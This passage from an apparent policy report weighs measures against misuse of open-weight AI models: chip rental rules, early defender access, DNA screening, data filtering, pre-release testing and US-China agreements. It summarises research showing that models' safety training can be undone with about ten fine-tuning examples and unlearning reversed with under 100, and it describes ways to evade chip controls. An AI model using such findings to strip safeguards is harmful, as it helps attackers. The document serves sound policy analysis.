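| Policy | What scarce thing it acts on | How someone could get round it | Cost to ordinary users | Evidence |
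|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on buying and renting chips | Advanced chips | Smuggling, front companies, small rentals | Paperwork and delays at data centres | Fair for slowing developers, poor for stopping users |
| Early access for defenders | Time before attackers catch up | Theft, distillation, an early rival release | People outside the chosen group wait | Good on the length of the lead, thin on how defenders use it |
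| Defence where the harm happens | Materials and unrepaired flaws | Careless sellers, machines nobody updates | Security spending, checks on orders | Largely untested |
| Filtering training data | Specialist knowledge | Giving the model the missing material | Weaker help for legitimate specialists | Promising for weapons, weak for hacking |
| Testing before publication | The developer's last chance to hold back | Publishing from another country | Later releases | Mostly developers' own tests |
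| Controls tied to the best open-weight model | The lead of closed models | Choosing a favourable measure | Small | None, because nobody enforced them |
| Agreement among producer countries | The few organisations able to train leading models | Releases from third countries | Fewer or later free models | Statements of intent |

### Why chips resist copying

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but each chip has to be manufactured, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. *Artificial Intelligence* measures supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of the leading AI models scores about 1,150, as concentrated as a market with eight or nine equal suppliers. Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does close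 to 90% of the work. The supply of machines that print the finest circuits is a monopoly, with a score of 10,000.

The same paper cites research by Sastry and colleagues, who consider computing power unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it. A large cluster of chips needs a building and a large power supply, whereas a model's weights fit on a few disks.

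#### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that American firms could not ship to them. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As late as 6 November, Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) described Moonshot AI as looking for Nvidia chips in Europe through this gap in the controls.

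A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of the remote-access loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

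The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Linked data centres that share work count as one. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will end up in China. The United States may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rules make exceptions for some ordinary business. Shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries only have to be reported, and the rental limit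 doesn't apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

#### The effect on Moonshot

In the week of the announcement, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

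A longer interval between releases matters even if each new model trails the best closed models by no more than before. Suppose every Moonshot release matches the best closed model of three months earlier. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With a release every year, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Other developers might release models in the meantime, but the rule covers every Chinese company.

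Moonshot's estimate describes the worst case, because the company could still rent below the limit and a data centre could apply for a licence. China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would respond if Washington acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

#### Checking who rents the chips

To comply with the rule, a data centre has to find out where each customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and add up the computing power that all the covered customers use. It also has to keep checking after the chips arrive, because the rule can apply if it later starts serving Chinese companies. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 directly to China case by case, and its conditions also include customer checks and safeguards on remote use, according to Baker McKenzie.

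A Chinese developer could hide behind a front company or rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Those scattered chips could run a model for customers well enough, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model, because chips must exchange results constantly during training.

Buyers also get chips through smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. Confusion about the law may also have helped buyers. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Blackwell chips without licences after Washington stopped enforcing part of its rules in May 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS had required licences for Chinese-owned companies in any country since November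 2023, and it had to remind suppliers of this in May 2026.

A developer short of chips can also save computing power by training on the output of someone else's model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, in which Reuters found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset the chip limits. In the longer term, experts told AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), the controls give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. The 2007 export rule had a similar effect on Chinese suppliers, so the new rule will probably slow developers most in its first few years.

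#### Why small-scale use escapes

The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3 would use about a twelfth of the rental limit if they were H100s, and the minimum of eight would use about 1%. A lower limit would cover more of the users who rent chips to run the model, but also thousands of ordinary businesses.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Chip controls can limit how many organisations train the world's largest models, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips. They cannot stop someone with eight chips in a basement, and the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling. According to Stanford figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November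 2022 and October 2024, which means it halved about every three months.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance also falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and reports that a company offered the same performance two years later for a tenth of that. By early 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller firms, and perhaps one day to individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

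### Giving defenders a head start

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, the time before it spreads is still useful. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can see what leading models will soon let attackers do, and it ends when attackers can get a model with that ability. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

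Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models to a small group of defenders is the clearest example of a policy that does not depend on exclusive control of a model. The House chairmen put Mythos Preview's lead at about five months, within UK AISI's range of four to seven months for hacking.

Suppose a software company gets the restricted model on the first day and needs two months to find the flaws in its software, repair them and publish an update. Its customers then have two to five months to install the update before an equally capable open-weight model appears. The table shows how many machines would still be vulnerable at that point.

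| How quickly customers update | Lead of four months | Lead of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining machines each month | 25% | 3% |
| A tenth of the remaining machines each month | 81% | 59% |

The first row might describe office computers, and the second hospital or factory equipment that is awkward to switch off. Three more months would protect most of the remaining office computers but leave most of the factory equipment exposed. Updating the factory equipment as quickly as the office computers would protect more of it than the extra three months would.

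The example is optimistic in one respect, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox used this information, so attackers may not have to wait for a model that can find flaws unaided.

#### What could shorten the head start

The lead ends early if someone steals or distils the restricted model, or if a rival releases one as good. The government can also waste part of the lead, as it did when the June order took Mythos 5 away from its defenders for two weeks, about a tenth of the lead they could expect.

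Most of the harm from limiting early access falls on organisations outside the chosen group. A small hospital can benefit when its software supplier has early access, but it can't use the model to check its own systems. A foreign company may get neither benefit if the developer or the government chooses only American partners.

Toner only partly accepts the argument that defenders with the newer model will always be safe because it can counter anything an older one does. A newer model can write a better repair, but somebody still has to install it. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer on the day somebody discovered it.

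Toner's post describes a gap of a couple of years between when a capability needs a world-class cluster and when it needs only a high-end gaming chip. In hacking, closed models now lead open-weight models by a matter of months. That is long enough to repair important software and perhaps to stockpile protective equipment, but not to develop the universal flu vaccine on Toner's list. Preparation against engineered diseases therefore has to start from a forecast, and Toner already thought the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was clear enough to act on.

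### Defending where the harm happens

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Access controls act on the spread. The measures that Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation act on the last three steps, so they work the same way whether the attacker used Claude, a stolen copy of it or a downloaded model.

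In the example of a terrorist attack on a power grid, "avoidance" means making the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through agreements that let countries prosecute attackers abroad. "Defence" means stopping an attempt from succeeding, with AI tools that protect networks and operators that share warnings. "Remedy" means limiting the damage with spare equipment and plans for quick repair. This approach resembles climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build flood defences.

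#### Checking orders for DNA

A person with an AI-written plan for making a virus still needs its genetic material, usually by ordering DNA from a company that makes it. Under DNA synthesis screening, the company compares the order with the genes of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Because the screening applies to physical DNA, it doesn't depend on whether the plan came from a restricted model or an open-weight one.

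An attacker could look for a company that doesn't screen, or order short pieces of DNA from several companies and join them. Screening by nine in ten companies might therefore stop most careless attackers but few well-informed ones, much as a law against strong encryption would. Screening is a small burden for legitimate biologists, mainly some paperwork and a wait on orders that look suspicious.

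The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups DNA screening with other resilience measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks and teaching people to recognise AI-generated falsehoods. It calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". But the gaps in screening are easy to identify, and governments could close many of them by requiring every DNA company to screen.

#### Harms with no late checkpoint

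This approach needs a step between the model's output and the damage where someone can intervene. Hacking has such a step because repairing a flaw protects against attacks that exploit it with any model. Better defences at the South Korean banks would have protected them whichever model the attackers had chosen. Synthetic child sexual abuse material has almost no such step, because the harm begins once the image exists. Police can still prosecute the person who made it, but no seller or security team can intervene before the harm begins.

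Bernardi and colleagues give their measures as examples and make no claim about how well each would work. They argue for them mostly by pointing to the weaknesses of restricting models. Such restrictions also block good uses, such as those of a virology student (their example), while screening DNA orders does not limit what the student can ask a model.

Adaptation shifts costs to the organizations that need protection. If a developer publishes a model that is good at hacking, hospitals and water companies pay for the extra security. Restricting the model's release would put more of the cost on the developer and on the people who wanted to use it. Governments could share the expense by paying for repairs to essential systems.

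### Limits set before release

A developer controls a model until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or test what the model can do.

#### Filtering the training data

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to reverse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten specially written examples, for under 20 cents. They did this to the open-weight Llama 2 and also to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train further through a service OpenAI sold. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, is not much harder to reverse. Researchers have done so with fewer than 100 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues.

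Filtering removes harmful material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly than later changes do. Filtering seems to work better against complicated abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is probably because developing a weapon requires many specialised facts, while a model can write an insult in ordinary language.

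Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that filtering may do little to prevent hacking. Filtering cut the model's success rate from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting flaws probably depends largely on general programming skill, which most customers are paying for.

These results leave several things open:

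- Training collections are so large that nobody can be sure of having removed everything dangerous.
- Someone who has the missing documents can paste them into a request or train the model on them. For a novice, finding those documents may be the hard part, so filtering could still help against the least skilled.
- Moonshot measured its own model with its own benchmark, and its result doesn't carry over to biology.

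Filtering also makes models less useful to legitimate specialists. Security staff who wanted to test their company's network with Kimi K3.1 Pro got a slightly weaker tool, and medical researchers could lose more if a developer filtered out most virology.

#### Testing the weights

Developers have to test the most dangerous version of a model that somebody else could make before they publish its weights, because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models by retraining them for harmful uses. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to run tests and then published them anyway, which shows that a delay doesn't commit the developer to acting on the results. Moonshot sells access to its models for about ten days before publishing the weights, which adds evidence from real users.

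Testing a model before release makes ordinary users wait days or weeks for it. The larger weakness is that the results cover only what the model could do when it was tested. Once the weights are out, people may find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to better tools.

Lawmakers also have to decide which models to test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that smaller models that people can run at home may fall below this threshold. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, so whoever does it doesn't take on the extra duties either. That is a good reason to test the original model without its safeguards. Neither gap justifies dropping the threshold, though, because the most capable open-weight models take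 a lot of computing power to train.

A testing law outside China can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model, but an American testing law could keep hosts from selling access to untested models. That law would have the same limits as a ban on hosting.

### Controls that lapse when a substitute appears

The US government once accounted for substitutes in a rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of closed models' weights, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while preserving access for countries that accepted security conditions.

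The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to published weights or to any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each strong open-weight release would therefore have automatically exempted the closed models it overtook. Under the ordinary foreign availability test, officials must first decide that a control has become pointless, and they rarely have.

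If the rule had still applied in late 2026 and officials had compared models by the index Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.1 would have left the controlled list on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was 64 days after Fable 5.1 went on sale. Claude Fable 5.2 would have stayed on the list because it scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The example also shows that a single score can hide differences in specific abilities, since Moonshot's filtering may have left Fable 5.1 the better of the two models at hacking. A rule about security would need a separate comparison for each dangerous ability, and companies would then argue over the tests, as they could over GLM-5.3's hacking results. Counting training operations would avoid these arguments but would underrate a model that needed little compute because it learned from a stronger one.

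An indexed rule places little burden on ordinary users, because it never blocks their access to a closed model that is no better than a free one. It does not protect against a series of open-weight releases that each add some danger, because the threshold rises with them. It also covered only the transfer of weights, so it would not have applied to foreigners who chatted with Fable 5 without receiving its weights. An indexed order could still have helped in June 2026 by requiring officials to compare Fable 5 with other public models before it went offline.

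Nobody knows how the exemption would have worked in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025, the month when companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule on rented chips formally abolished the earlier rule, including its category for model weights, in November 2026.

### Agreement among the countries that produce models

Very few countries could help produce the next leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement between these two governments could cover nearly every leading model, open or closed, before its release.

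The United States and China moved closer on AI in 2026, but only in general terms. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. None of these public statements commits either country to test models before publication or to hold back weights.

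Disputes between the United States and China over the same companies make a firmer agreement harder. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the tension over allegations that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by extracting abilities from American models and using export-controlled Nvidia hardware. In November, the same month as the talks, the United States restricted rented chips and China threatened countermeasures. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should limit their open-weight models, one of China's advantages, while Washington limits China's access to chips.

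Both governments still have something to gain from cooperating, since neither wants a criminal to have a model that helps make a pathogen, whichever country the model came from. They could agree, for instance, to test models for help with biological weapons before anyone publishes the weights, which would require much less than ending open-weight releases. A developer elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, could still publish without such a test, though its government might join the agreement. The tests would also make startups and universities wait longer for some models.

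#### Checking that the other side complies

Supporters of controls often point to nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear controls have required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. An agreement to permanently keep a given AI ability from spreading would have the same problem.

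*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes an international body for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and controls built into chips. A chip could produce a tamper-resistant record of the work it does, and could limit how much it does for anyone without such records. Chips already in use lack these features, and the paper acknowledges that the method raises hard questions about surveillance.

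Toner doubts that such features would stop terrorists, who need few chips, but finds them promising for checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would then look for training runs that occupy whole data centres, which are much harder to hide than a copied file. They would still need a way to inspect older chips, and both governments would have to trust the design.

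### Does restriction only move the problem?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign hosts, smuggled chips and private copies that nobody can monitor. If so, a cutoff could make misuse worse, depending on how many misusers move elsewhere and how well the supplier was policing them before.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and the supplier stops 60% of them, so 400 succeed. If the government then cuts off all 1,000, and everyone who moves to an unmonitored model succeeds there, the cutoff reduces harm only if fewer than 400 move. If the supplier had been stopping 90%, the cutoff would increase harm once more than 100 moved. With a weaker substitute that lets only half of those who move do the harm, replacing the 60% filter with a cutoff would reduce harm as long as fewer than 800 moved.

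The paper's evidence shows that some people move to substitutes, but doesn't establish how many. A Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. An organisation could be counted because of a single employee, so most of its staff may have obeyed. Many of these tools are also hosted services, so a supplier could still see the requests even though the employer couldn't. The $160 million of smuggled chips was evasion, but it was only slightly more than the value of the single contract that Moonshot gave up when the rental rule came out.

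Earlier restrictions had mixed results. Russia did not replace about half of the trade it lost, and many Italian programmers seem to have gone without ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI's block did not visibly reduce ChatGPT use among Chinese scientists. These studies all cover ordinary users or importers. A determined misuser would probably switch to a substitute more readily, especially now that good open-weight models cost so little.

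*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a stronger case when it recommends supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. After OpenAI's 2024 block, Chinese companies that could still use Azure had little reason to turn to a reseller, and Microsoft could still identify them. The paper concedes that a supervised service won't keep users who want to avoid supervision.
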